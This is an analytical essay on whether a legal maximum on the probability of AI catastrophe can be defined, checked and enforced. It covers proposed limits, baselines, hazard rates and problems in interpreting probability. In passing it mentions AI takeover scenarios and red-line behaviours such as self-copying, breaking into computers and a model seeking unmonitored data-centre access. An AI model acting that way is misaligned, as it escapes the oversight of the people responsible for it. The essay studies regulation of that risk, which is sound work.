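# Whether a legal maximum on the probability of AI catastrophe is a meaningful compliance quantity

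## What would a legal limit on the probability of AI catastrophe say?

A probability limit is a legal rule that allows an activity only if the probability of a stated harm is below a stated number. Regulators of nuclear power and civil aviation have used such numbers for decades, and some people who study AI risk now want one for advanced AI systems. A company could deploy a system or keep it running only while the probability of a catastrophe stayed below the limit. "Catastrophe" in these proposals usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI, though some legal texts use the word for much smaller disasters.

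A legal limit on the probability of AI catastrophe would be modeled on something like a speed limit. A police officer enforces a speed limit by comparing the car's speed with the number on the sign. Speed is a compliance quantity, meaning a quantity that a law limits and that an inspector uses to decide whether the law was kept. It is far less obvious that the probability of an AI catastrophe can be used this way, because no such catastrophe has happened and no instrument measures how likely one is.

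### Two proposed numbers

The stricter of the two best-developed proposals comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI. Russell puts the acceptable chance of extinction at about one in 100 million a year. He explains his reasoning in Damian Whitworth's interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). If people accept one chance in ten million a year of a nuclear meltdown, he argues, the acceptable chance of extinction must be lower, between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

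The nuclear premise is uncertain. According to Tanit Koch's column *Germansplaining*, Russell told a conference in Munich in January 2026 that the accepted risk of a meltdown is one in a million a year, ten times the figure in the interview. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on risk management for AI, reports that American reactor designers must show an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years. That limit is 100 to 1,000 times looser than Russell's two figures. He may have a worse accident in mind, since core damage does not always release radiation. But tightening the regulator's limit by the interview's factor of ten to a hundred would give one in 100,000 to one in a million a year. That factor is also a judgement, and presumably nobody thinks extinction is only a hundred times worse than a meltdown.

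Russell has a second argument for the same number, which seems better. Russell made it in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to a for-profit company. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the testimony. Russell argues that AI should add no more risk than humanity already faces "from asteroids and so on", and that the level people would accept is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". This argument compares one extinction risk with another, so nobody has to decide how many meltdowns would be as bad as human extinction.

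The burden of proof matters as much as the number. Russell wants developers to show before deployment that they meet the limit, as makers of medicines and aircraft must show that their products are safe. Stellar Moments' webinar summary, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), paraphrases the companies as answering that they do not know how to comply with any requirement on risk, so there should be none. Russell replies that the same argument would be poorly received from the builders of a nuclear power station. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) had already blamed the companies for the difficulty because they chose a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements.

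That reply has force as an argument about responsibility, but it could make the specific number irrelevant for now. Russell also said in the testimony that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on extinction risk, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. If no developer can demonstrate any upper bound, limits of one in a thousand and one in a billion would both mean that nobody may deploy. The rule would then work as a ban, whatever its figure, until the science improves.

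The second proposal is far looser. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, lists several ways the US government could slow the most advanced AI development. It treats a limit on risk as the ideal option if regulators could carry it out well, and gives the example "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Existential risk here means the risk that humanity permanently loses control of its future or dies out. Outside assessors with deep access to each company would estimate the risk.

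One percent a month comes to about 11 percent over a year for a single company, roughly eleven million times Russell's limit. The limits differ so much because Russell asks what risk humanity would accept, while the AI Futures Project asks what the United States could achieve on its own while staying ahead of China. The project's 1 percent follows from illustrative guesses about how dangerous a fast transition to superhuman AI would be. The project compares its threshold with aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour and calls its own "enormously high".

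*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) uses a distinction from the older literature on risk between risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a society or a person will withstand, and a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. Russell starts from a tolerance and turns it into a threshold. The AI Futures Project proposes a threshold that hardly anyone would call tolerable, because it considers the likely alternative worse. Both could be sensible law, but a company that complied with the second could tell the public only that its system was less dangerous than it might have been, not that it was safe.

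### Risk, capability and compute

Most proposals to restrain AI development limit something easier to observe than risk. A capability threshold applies to what a system can do. In one example from the AI Futures Project, companies may use a model in their own AI research only if it scores below a set level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of AI ability. A compute threshold applies to the amount of computing power a company uses or the share it devotes to some purpose. Another of the project's examples would require a company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave less for building the next model.

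An auditor can check the 70 percent against the company's usage records. They may disagree about what counts as serving a customer, but that dispute is about facts in a data centre. The drawback is that computing power and capability are only proxies for the harm people fear. A company could follow the 70 percent rule and still use the remaining computing power to train something dangerous, or break the rule by running harmless experiments. A risk threshold would target the harm itself, and unlike a compute rule, it would reward a company for choosing a slower but safer design. The writers acknowledge that risk assessment is subjective, so a hostile or incompetent government could abuse a risk threshold more easily than a compute rule.

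Russell has tried a middle way. In the 2024 talk, Russell objected to asking for a proof of safety because "safe" is too general a property to define, and made much the same point to the German business daily Handelsblatt in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (January 2026). The talk therefore proposed red lines, specific behaviours that a developer must show its system will not engage in, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. This makes the harm clearer, but specifying how sure the developer must be still requires a probability. In the later webinar, Russell set different tolerances for different harms. An AI system that passes itself off as human once a month might be acceptable, whereas the limit for extinction is one in 100 million. Russell has also urged governments, in an interview with NDTV, to set acceptable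 levels of risk for each type of consequence. The extinction limit is best read as the strictest of such levels.

### The law in late 2026

Neither number is law. American rule-makers have defined catastrophic AI risk by specifying how severe the disaster must be, while describing its probability only with adjectives. One example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, promoted in Congress in autumn 2026. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of catastrophic risk: a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the language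 on risk thresholds came directly from existing California law. Those thresholds cover the number of people killed or seriously injured and the dollar value of the damage, and the definition gives no figure for probability.

A court applying it would have to decide for itself whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 51 deaths is "material", or a one-in-a-million chance. Before using the draft's power to block a model, federal officials would also have to find that the threat is imminent and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the draft puts no numbers on these conditions either. Some politicians want licensing instead. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, called for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft, with certification before release and criminal penalties for skipping it, but his list of demands does not specify what level of risk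 would qualify for a certificate. A probability limit needs a severity clause like Anthropic's to define the harm, but the clause does not set a maximum probability, which is the contested part.

### What the word "probability" could mean

To set this limit, a legislator would have to write something like "the probability of extinction shall be less than one in 100 million a year". Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about what such a sentence means, and their disagreement matters more here than in most law.

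On the frequentist reading, a probability is the share of cases in a long series in which an event happens. If a coin's probability of heads is one half, about half of a long series of tosses will land heads. Probability on this reading is a fact about the coin and its tosses, whatever anyone believes, and more tosses bring the estimate closer to it.

Some events can happen only once, such as the fall of a particular government before the end of this year, so nobody can repeat the year many times and count how often they occur. Yet people say that the chance of such an event is 30 percent, and they seem to mean something by it. On the Bayesian reading, they are reporting a degree of belief, or credence, on a scale from 0 (certain that it will not happen) to 1 (certain that it will). Evidence changes the credence according to Bayes' rule: the odds on a hypothesis after the evidence equal the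 odds before it, multiplied by how many times as probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a box holds a fair coin and a two-headed one, and someone takes one out without looking. Their credence that it is the two-headed coin starts at 1/2, or odds of 1 to 1. They toss it three times and get three heads. The two-headed coin always does that, and the fair coin does it one time in eight, so the odds become 8 to 1 and the credence rises to 8/9. The credence rose because the person learned more about the coin, although the coin itself stayed the same. Someone who had seen which coin was drawn would have had a credence of 0 or 1 all along.

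An AI catastrophe of the kind Russell describes would happen at most once, so it resembles the government example more than the coin example. But the argument for the limit relies on both readings of probability. The American reactor rule concerns an expected frequency of core damage, and a figure for asteroids can be based on a long record of impacts. The estimates that Russell compares with these benchmarks are credences. Whitworth lists 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google. In the testimony, Russell called a similar figure from the economist Daron Acemoglu a "best guess", given everything Acemoglu understands about the technology, the state of safety research and the likelihood of regulation, which is close to a textbook description of a credence. Anyone who says that AI is too dangerous by some enormous factor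 is therefore dividing a person's belief by something much more like a frequency. This may be legitimate, but it needs an argument, and a statute would have to specify which kind of quantity it limits.

### Three tests for the number

A speed limit works as law because it has three properties, and a probability limit needs them too.

The limit has to be definite, so the rule must fix what the number refers to. Russell's own statements show how easily this can shift. In the interview, he says present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous; in Koch's account of the Munich talk, the factor is ten million. Dividing a 10 percent chance of extinction, with no period attached, by one in 100 million a year gives ten million. Spreading the 10 percent over ten to a hundred years first gives the smaller factors. If the rule allowed both readings, a developer accused of exceeding the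 limit would have a good defence, because the result could differ by a factor of up to a hundred.

The limit must also be checkable, meaning that competent assessors with the same evidence should reach the same verdict even if their estimates differ. Estimates of 10 percent and 25 percent are both far above a limit of one in 100 million a year, whatever plausible period they cover, so assessors with either estimate would find a breach. A limit of 1 percent a month is much closer to such estimates once they are spread over several years, so the same disagreement could change the verdict. Existing assessments offer little guidance so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an outside assessment of risk at AI companies, but as the AI Futures Project points out, it contains no quantitative estimates.

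Finally, the limit has to be refutable, meaning that obtainable evidence could show a breach before a catastrophe. Police can use a radar gun, for example, to show that a driver was speeding even if he hit nobody. The AI Futures Project accepts that assessment after the event is useless when a single failure is irreversible, so an inspector would have to be able to find the breach beforehand. Even a catastrophe would not strictly prove a breach, because an event with a one in 100 million chance can still happen to a company that complied. A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence of compliance, since a company whose risk was a thousand times Russell's limit would still have a 99.999% chance of getting through the year without one.

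## Which event, which period and which comparison does the number refer to?

Suppose a law requires the probability of catastrophe from a deployment to stay below 1 percent. Nobody could apply this limit until its drafters specified five things: what counts as a catastrophe, which activity the limit covers, the period, which safeguards assessors should assume, and the baseline. The baseline determines whether the number covers the whole risk or only what the system adds to risks that would exist without it. Each choice can change the number severalfold, even if the system and everyone's opinion of it stay the same.

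### The event, the activity and the period

The AI Futures Project says in a footnote that it is hard to pinpoint when an irreversible AI takeover occurs, because a takeover would probably consist of many steps that each give the AI a little more power. A late marker would be the deaths of more than a billion people. Early markers would be a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's data centre, or the US government losing the ability to shut down the leading AI companies. The project prefers early markers because governments may have lost the power to intervene long before a late one, but it concedes that early markers are vaguer and may be harder to agree on.

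Most takeovers that killed a billion people would pass an early marker first, but some that passed an early marker would never kill that many. A limit of 1 percent is therefore stricter if it applies to the early marker. The drafters also have to decide whether misuse counts. A terrorist attack that killed a billion people with an AI-designed virus would meet the late marker even though no AI had taken over.

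The word "deployment" usually suggests a public release, which may be the wrong activity to limit. Companies use their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them, and a limit on releases would not cover a takeover that began in those weeks. Outsiders also know far less about these internal decisions than about releases, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends a new risk report whenever a company starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

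A model also has no single, fixed level of risk. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines risk as expected harm and notes that it can change with the data, the computing power or the conditions of use. The AI Futures Project avoids both problems by limiting the risk from a company's whole ongoing operation over a stated future period.

For the period, aviation and nuclear regulators use units such as the flight-hour and the plant-year, which tie the number to a fairly constant amount of activity. A company-month (one AI company operating for one month) covers a much less constant amount, since the company may run ten times as many copies of a much stronger model a year later. Harm can also come long after the act that causes it, so the project's limit on the risk that companies "incur" per month could refer to the chance that the catastrophe happens in that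 month or the chance that something done in that month eventually causes it. If a company publishes a model in March and somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe the following January, the March figure is almost zero on the first reading. The project acknowledges a version of this problem, which is that short-sighted assessments could miss the risk that competitors steal a model or train their own on its outputs.

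### Safeguards that might fail

Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level with safeguards in place. A limit on inherent risk would give a company no credit for its safeguards, so a legal limit should presumably apply to residual risk. But residual risk is easy to understate. Suppose the safeguards fail in one month out of a hundred, and the monthly chance of catastrophe is 0.01 percent when they hold and 20 percent when they fail. The overall monthly chance is then about 0.21 percent, 21 times what the company would report if it assumed that its safeguards always hold.

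*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues for this reason that companies should publish test results both with and without safeguards, because only the results without safeguards show how much risk would arise if someone bypassed them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin that allows for people circumventing or switching off the safeguards. Some of the relevant safeguards are promises about conduct. If a company promises to withdraw a model caught seeking unmonitored access to its data centre, an assessor has to judge how likely the managers are to withdraw a model that is earning money.

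### Total risk or added risk

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a system and the risk in some baseline situation without it. This measure is sensible for many harms. For example, criminals attacked computers before AI existed, and a law should not attribute all such attacks to a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore favors marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, provided that the limit is in absolute terms, since a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from sharks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) observes that scenarios in which humans lose control of AI have no baseline without AI. The marginal risk of takeover, measured against a world without advanced AI, is therefore the total risk.

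A limit on added risk may not limit total risk if the baseline includes other AI systems. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline of, for example, 2023 technology from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. With the newer baseline, each model can look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If a law allowed each release to be 10 percent riskier than the one before, 25 legal releases could raise the risk to almost eleven times its starting level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth. A fixed baseline prevents it, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists such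 "static historical standards" as one of the two approaches open to developers, alongside marginal risk.

Several companies can also meet a limit on marginal risk at the same time, even when the total risk is high. A comment under the forum post *marginal risk is bs* starts from three developers with an independent 80 percent chance each. Suppose that this is the chance of building a superhuman system, and that if anyone builds one, the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent. The total risk is then 86.4 percent with two developers and 89.3 percent with three. Each company can truthfully say that it adds less than 3 percentage points to the risk from the other two, so all three would meet a marginal limit of 3 percentage points. The additions shrink as the total grows because a company adds risk only in cases where the others would not have caused a catastrophe anyway.

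When the existing risk is low, another dangerous model adds nearly its full risk to the total. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that if one risky model carries a 1 percent chance of a loss-of-control event, a second could double it. The total might be even higher, because escaped systems could exchange code or amplify each other's behaviour. A rival's dangerous model is therefore a poor excuse for having one's own, and the excuse sounds convincing mainly when the existing risk is already very high.

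Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen companies with a published safety framework in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. The change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards had to stay more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy said it might lower its safeguards in a similar case because its own models would add little risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to openly published models, treating a model as adding minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. It adds that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm may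 follow, since users can modify the model afterwards.

Under such a clause in a statute, a company whose system adds 3 percent, and therefore breaks a limit of 1 percent, could become compliant overnight because a competitor published something similar with no safeguards. The company would comply without having changed anything, even though the world had become more dangerous. Williams and colleagues compare this to an airline that asks its regulator for permission to lower its safety standards because a competitor has killed more passengers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if the baseline also included models that rivals are expected to build, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

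For takeover, the law should therefore limit the total risk from a company's operation, or measure risk against a fixed date before the systems in question existed. The companies' own documents would be little help to someone drafting the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

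### Where 1 percent a month comes from

The AI Futures Project's limit is a good test of these distinctions because the project states the guesses behind it. It supposes that AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance of irreversible takeover during that time. Regulation might reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. From these figures, and counting three leading companies, the project concludes that the average risk would be roughly 1 percent a month for each company.

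The calculation uses a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*H*).

The formula is exponential because a later month adds risk only if the world has survived the earlier ones. Solving for the cumulative hazard gives *H* = −ln(1 − *P*), so a 40 percent risk corresponds to a hazard of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and 0.51 divided by 54 is about 0.95 percent per company-month, which is the project's "roughly 1%". The same calculation for the 75 percent risk at full speed gives about 2.6 percent.

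But the transition takes 18 months without regulation, and the limit is meant to slow it down. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. If they used that whole year, the transition would last 30 months, or 90 company-months, and the average risk per company per month would have to fall to about 0.57 percent to keep the total at 40 percent. A constant 1 percent per company per month would allow a total of 42 percent over 18 months and 60 percent over 30. With six companies instead of three, it would allow 66 percent over 18 months. A regulator could enforce the limit perfectly and still miss the 40 percent target by a wide margin, because the limit doesn't fix the number of months or companies.

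### Running a model and building a stronger one

An average is also a poor basis for setting the maximum, since the risk would probably be highest in the last months of the transition. According to the project, the monthly maximum would therefore have to be higher than 1 percent. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the proposal mathematically and calculates such a maximum.

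In the model, a lab divides its growing computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later model. The hazard has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in operation, and it accumulates with every month of use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accumulates with each gain in ability, however long the gain takes. The monthly hazard is

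*λ* = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × exp(−*S*),

where *h* is the state hazard per month, *k* the step hazard per unit of ability gained, *v* the speed at which ability rises, and *S* the stock of safety knowledge.

Because step hazard and state hazard accumulate differently, a limit per month and a limit per release would have different effects. Suppose an advance carries a step hazard of 3 percent. A company could meet a limit of 1 percent a month by spreading the advance over four months, at 0.75 percent each plus the state hazard. The step hazard would still add up to 3 percent, and the slower schedule would add months of state hazard. Under a limit of 1 percent per release, the company would have to make the advance safer or divide it into several smaller releases. Once a model had passed, however, the company could run it for ten years without the state hazard counting toward the limit.

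Slowing down therefore reduces total risk only if something useful happens in the extra time. Gan tested a monthly ceiling under ten different assumptions about how safety research works, and its effect on the probability of catastrophe ranged from a fall of 74 percentage points to a rise of 24.

In the main scenario, which takes its inputs from the AI Futures Project, the full-speed hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month by the end of the transition. A hazard rate can exceed 1, and a rate of 1.20 sustained for a month means about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe in that month. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, about 1.6 percent each, because a lab held to that ceiling would finish exactly a year late. A lab at full speed would stay under the ceiling for the first 13 months and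 then exceed it.

To stay under the ceiling to the end, the lab must reduce the final model's hazard by a factor of 57. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, this takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. The lab has 30 months, so no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed. One policy can meet both if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Under this policy, the lab spends a year only on safety, then develops at the original pace while putting all its spare computing power into safety. At 0.69 times the assumed productivity, this leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. These figures follow from the project's guesses, and Gan does not present them as estimates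 of the real risk.

For a drafter, the most important number is the risk that the ceiling alone permits. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a cumulative hazard of 1.476, which means a 77.2 percent chance of catastrophe. That is slightly worse than the scenario's starting figure of 75 percent. The simulated policies do far better because their hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time, but the monthly limit doesn't require that. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total directly. A budget of 0.51 for all companies over the whole transition would limit the chance of catastrophe to the 40 percent that the AI Futures Project had in mind.

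### A limit with the gaps filled

A competent drafter could fill all of these gaps and make a probability limit specific. The law might forbid a company to operate in any month unless there is less than a 1 percent chance that its conduct that month will cause the US government to lose, within five years, the power to shut down the leading AI companies. It would define conduct to include internal use as well as releases, require assessors to count safeguards as the company actually runs them, including the chance that they fail, and rule out rivals' behaviour as an excuse. A second clause would cap the total probability for all companies over the whole transition. Lawyers would still argue about what "cause" means when two companies' systems act together, but courts deal with shared causes in other fields.

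The choices in such a law are political as well as technical, and some would make it much stricter than others. Once the legislature had made them, two assessors could no longer disagree just because one was thinking of extinction this century and the other of a lost data centre this month. But they could agree on every term and still estimate different probabilities, such as 0.2 percent and 5 percent. Averaging their estimates, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would give the regulator a figure to use, but it would not show that either assessor was wrong. To make that possible, the law would also need to define what makes a probability correct for one company in one month that will never be repeated.

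## Does a single deployment have a probability if probability means frequency?

Strictly speaking, a single deployment has no probability on the frequentist reading, because a probability belongs to a series of cases and a company-month is a single case. To give it a probability, we must first place it in a series, and the number depends on which series we choose.

John Venn, an early frequentist, wrote of the proportion of boys among births that "probability is nothing but that proportion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*). Richard von Mises later gave frequentism its most exact form. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he wrote that a theory of probability aims only to describe mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance. A life insurer can therefore speak of the probability of death among insured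 men aged 41 in some country. But for one of those men, von Mises wrote, the phrase "has no meaning at all for us", even if we know his health in detail. Yap (2022), writing for statistics teachers, endorses von Mises's maxim "first the collective, then the probability" and adds that no sensible collective can include a unique event.

A collective is an infinite sequence of outcomes in which the share of each outcome approaches a fixed limit. The limit must also be the same in any infinite subsequence selected by a rule that decides whether to include each outcome using only the outcomes before it, so gamblers can't improve their odds by choosing when to bet.

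Company-months would probably fail the second condition even if there were an endless supply of them. If 18-month AI transitions followed one another, with most of the danger in the final months, as in Li Gan's model, a gambler who bet on catastrophe only in the eighteenth month of each transition would win a larger share of bets than one who bet every month. For von Mises, then, "a company-month" would have no probability, although "the eighteenth company-month of a transition" might.

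### Real cases and imagined ones

The simplest version of the view, finite frequentism, defines the probability of an event as its share of the actual cases in some finite class. Its appeal for a lawmaker is that an inspector can count cases. The philosopher Alan Hájek published fifteen arguments against it in *“Mises redux” — Redux* (1996), and the most damaging here is the problem of the single case. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whether it is fair or biased.

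If a deployment counts as a class of one, its probability of catastrophe is 1 if a catastrophe follows and 0 otherwise. A limit on that probability would amount to a ban on causing a catastrophe. A reckless company that got lucky would have complied, and nobody could establish a breach until after the catastrophe.

A larger class is of limited help, because the frequency in a class of *n* cases must be a multiple of 1/*n*. The AI Futures Project's slowed transition contains 90 company-months. A single catastrophe among them would give a frequency of 1.1 percent, above the limit of 1 percent. Compliance would therefore require no catastrophes at all, and a limit of one in a billion would have the same effect.

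Hypothetical frequentism avoids this by defining probability as the share that *would* emerge if the series went on forever. A coin tossed once can then have a probability of one half. But nobody observes the infinite series, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a finite run of results puts no logical constraint on its limit. A coin could land tails on its first million tosses and still have a limiting frequency of heads of one half. The limit also depends on the order of the results, since rearranging an infinite sequence of heads and tails can make the share of heads converge to any value from zero to one. Hájek criticizes this version as thoroughly as the other in *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism*. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, frequentists face a dilemma, because actual frequencies are knowable but predict nothing beyond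 the cases already counted, while hypothetical frequencies are unknowable and imply nothing about finite samples.

Rejecting the use of a hypothetical infinite series seems too harsh for coin tosses. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* defends a more modest use of the infinite series, as an inexact description of a long finite one. This is adequate for casinos and insurers because they have a long finite series, but there is no such series of AI catastrophes to approximate.

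It is also unclear what the imagined repetitions would keep the same. Suppose we rerun a company's operations in March a billion times. If every detail stays the same, including the random numbers the software draws and every word its users type, then every rerun should end the same way (leaving aside any true randomness in physics), and the frequency is again 0 or 1. For the frequency to fall between 0 and 1, something has to vary. We might vary the users' requests, whether a security engineer is off sick, or the random starting values from which the company trained the model, and each choice could produce a different frequency.

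### Three classes for one model

Choosing what to vary is one form of the reference class problem, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed at length in the 1940s. A person can be a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the share of people who live to 80 differs between these classes. Each share is a real frequency, but none is *the* probability that he reaches 80.

A new frontier model is in the same position. Suppose the law sets a limit of 1 percent per release, and the model is the first that can automate AI research. The counts below are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

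| Reference class | Releases so far | Frequency of catastrophe so far | Frequency if the new release causes one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All software releases | 1,000,000 | 0 | about 0.0001% |
| All frontier model releases | 200 | 0 | about 0.5% |
| First releases of a model able to automate AI research | 0 | undefined | 100% |

Before the release, the model is well within the limit if the inspector uses either of the first two classes, but it has no frequency if the inspector uses the third. The last column shows that, on the first two classes, the company would still be within the limit even after causing the catastrophe.

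Most people would call the first class silly because a model that automates AI research is nothing like an update to a calendar app. I think they are plainly right, but their judgment relies on a view about what makes AI dangerous. The definition of frequency doesn't provide that view, because it covers only how to count cases within a class. A developer will prefer the class of frontier releases, and a critic will reply that earlier releases lacked the ability that makes this one dangerous.

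Courts face similar disputes, and in 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed settling them with a standard statistical tool. A University of Kent blog post describes the main method, Akaike's information criterion. It scores each way of dividing up the data by

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of quantities that the analyst has to estimate and *L* is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. The lowest score wins, so a finer division has to earn its extra complexity by fitting the data better. This is sensible when the outcomes vary. But if no release has caused a catastrophe, every division fits the record perfectly by estimating a frequency of zero in each class. *L* is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the score is simply 2*k*. The winner is the division with only one class, which here means all software releases. The method chooses the silliest class because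 the record contains no catastrophe that could tell the classes apart.

More recently, *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many individual predictions at once. These tools cannot solve it for one individual. One reason is that an ideal class would have the same frequency however anyone subdivided it, and no finite amount of data can verify this for every possible subdivision.

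A legislature could settle which class to use by naming one in the statute, for example all releases since 2023 of models above a certain training cost. The number would then be definite and an inspector could check it, but it would be the same for every company in the class. A developer that spent half its budget on safety would have the same figure as one that spent nothing, and could improve it only by waiting for more releases without a catastrophe, including its rivals'. Such an industry-wide statistic would be a poor basis for deciding whether one company broke the law.

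The difficulty remains even if probability is not interpreted as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other interpretations face versions of it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about judgements of individual cases. According to the 2023 paper, replacing physical probabilities with degrees of belief leaves open which objective facts should constrain those beliefs.

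### The narrowest class with data

Reichenbach's practical answer was to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. An insurer who knows the death rate for male non-smokers aged 41 should use it rather than the rate for all men. Reichenbach did not think this gave the individual a probability of his own. In a passage Fetzer quotes, he says a statement about a single case has only a "fictitious meaning", transferred from the general case. He kept such statements because they are useful for action.

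A statute could treat the frequency in a class as the probability for a single deployment, since the law already uses many such fictions. But the rule of choosing the narrowest class with available statistics often fails to pick one class. In *The Logic of Chance*, Venn supposes that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen and benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Neither class contains the other, so neither is narrower, and a doctor with no statistics on English tuberculosis patients does not know which figure to use. Likewise, a new AI model might belong to both the class of models that passed an outside audit and the class of models that can break into computers, when no earlier model belonged to both.

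The rule of using the narrowest class with data has a worse defect when applied to AI. A new model is most worrying when it can do something no earlier model could, and no statistics exist for a class defined by that new ability. The narrowest class with data will therefore leave out the feature that prompted the worry. An AI regulator who used the rule would systematically treat new dangers as old ones, while an insurer would lose only a little precision.

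### A chance without a series

Some philosophers have looked for a kind of physical probability that applies to single cases. Karl Popper proposed the propensity theory in 1957, partly to make sense of statements such as "the probability that this radium atom decays in 1600 years is 1/2". A propensity is a tendency of a physical situation to produce an outcome, much as fragility is a tendency of glass to break. If propensities exist, a company's situation in March might have a 0.3 percent or 4 percent propensity to end in catastrophe, and the statutory limit would apply to a real property of that situation.

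In *Varieties of propensity* (2000), Donald Gillies separates two kinds of propensity theory. Long-run theories attach propensities to repeatable conditions, which tend to produce certain frequencies over many repetitions. Popper's original theory was of this kind, and Gillies prefers this kind because experiments can test it. Single-case theories attach a propensity to one particular occasion, and Gillies objects that claims about such propensities are untestable and "metaphysical rather than scientific". *Single-case probabilities* (1991) argues instead that the propensity theory is the only objective account that makes proper sense of single cases. Even if that is right, it helps a regulator little, because measuring the propensity of a single deployment would require repeating that deployment, and the long-run theory also needs a series.

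Another objection is Humphreys' paradox. A sick patient may have a propensity to test positive, but it makes no sense to say that a positive test has a propensity to have come from a sick patient, because test results don't cause illness. An AI inspector would want to know a probability that runs backward in the same way, which is how likely a model is to be dangerous given that it passed its safety tests. Bayes' rule gives such probabilities, but they do not look like propensities. *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* argues that even Gillies's long-run version of the propensity theory is vulnerable to a variant of the paradox, because it identifies propensities with objective probabilities.

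The philosopher David Lewis offered a more promising way to give single cases an objective chance. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* uses a pair of dice to explain this kind of chance. The general probability of a double six applies to any roll of fair dice and never changes, whereas the chance that *this* roll today comes up double six has no stated reference class and can change over time. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis (1980) connected such chances to belief through his Principal Principle. Roughly, someone who knows that an event has a 10 percent chance, and has no other information about how it turns out, should believe to degree 0.1 that it will happen. If assessors knew the chance of an AI catastrophe in this sense, they would all have to report the same number.

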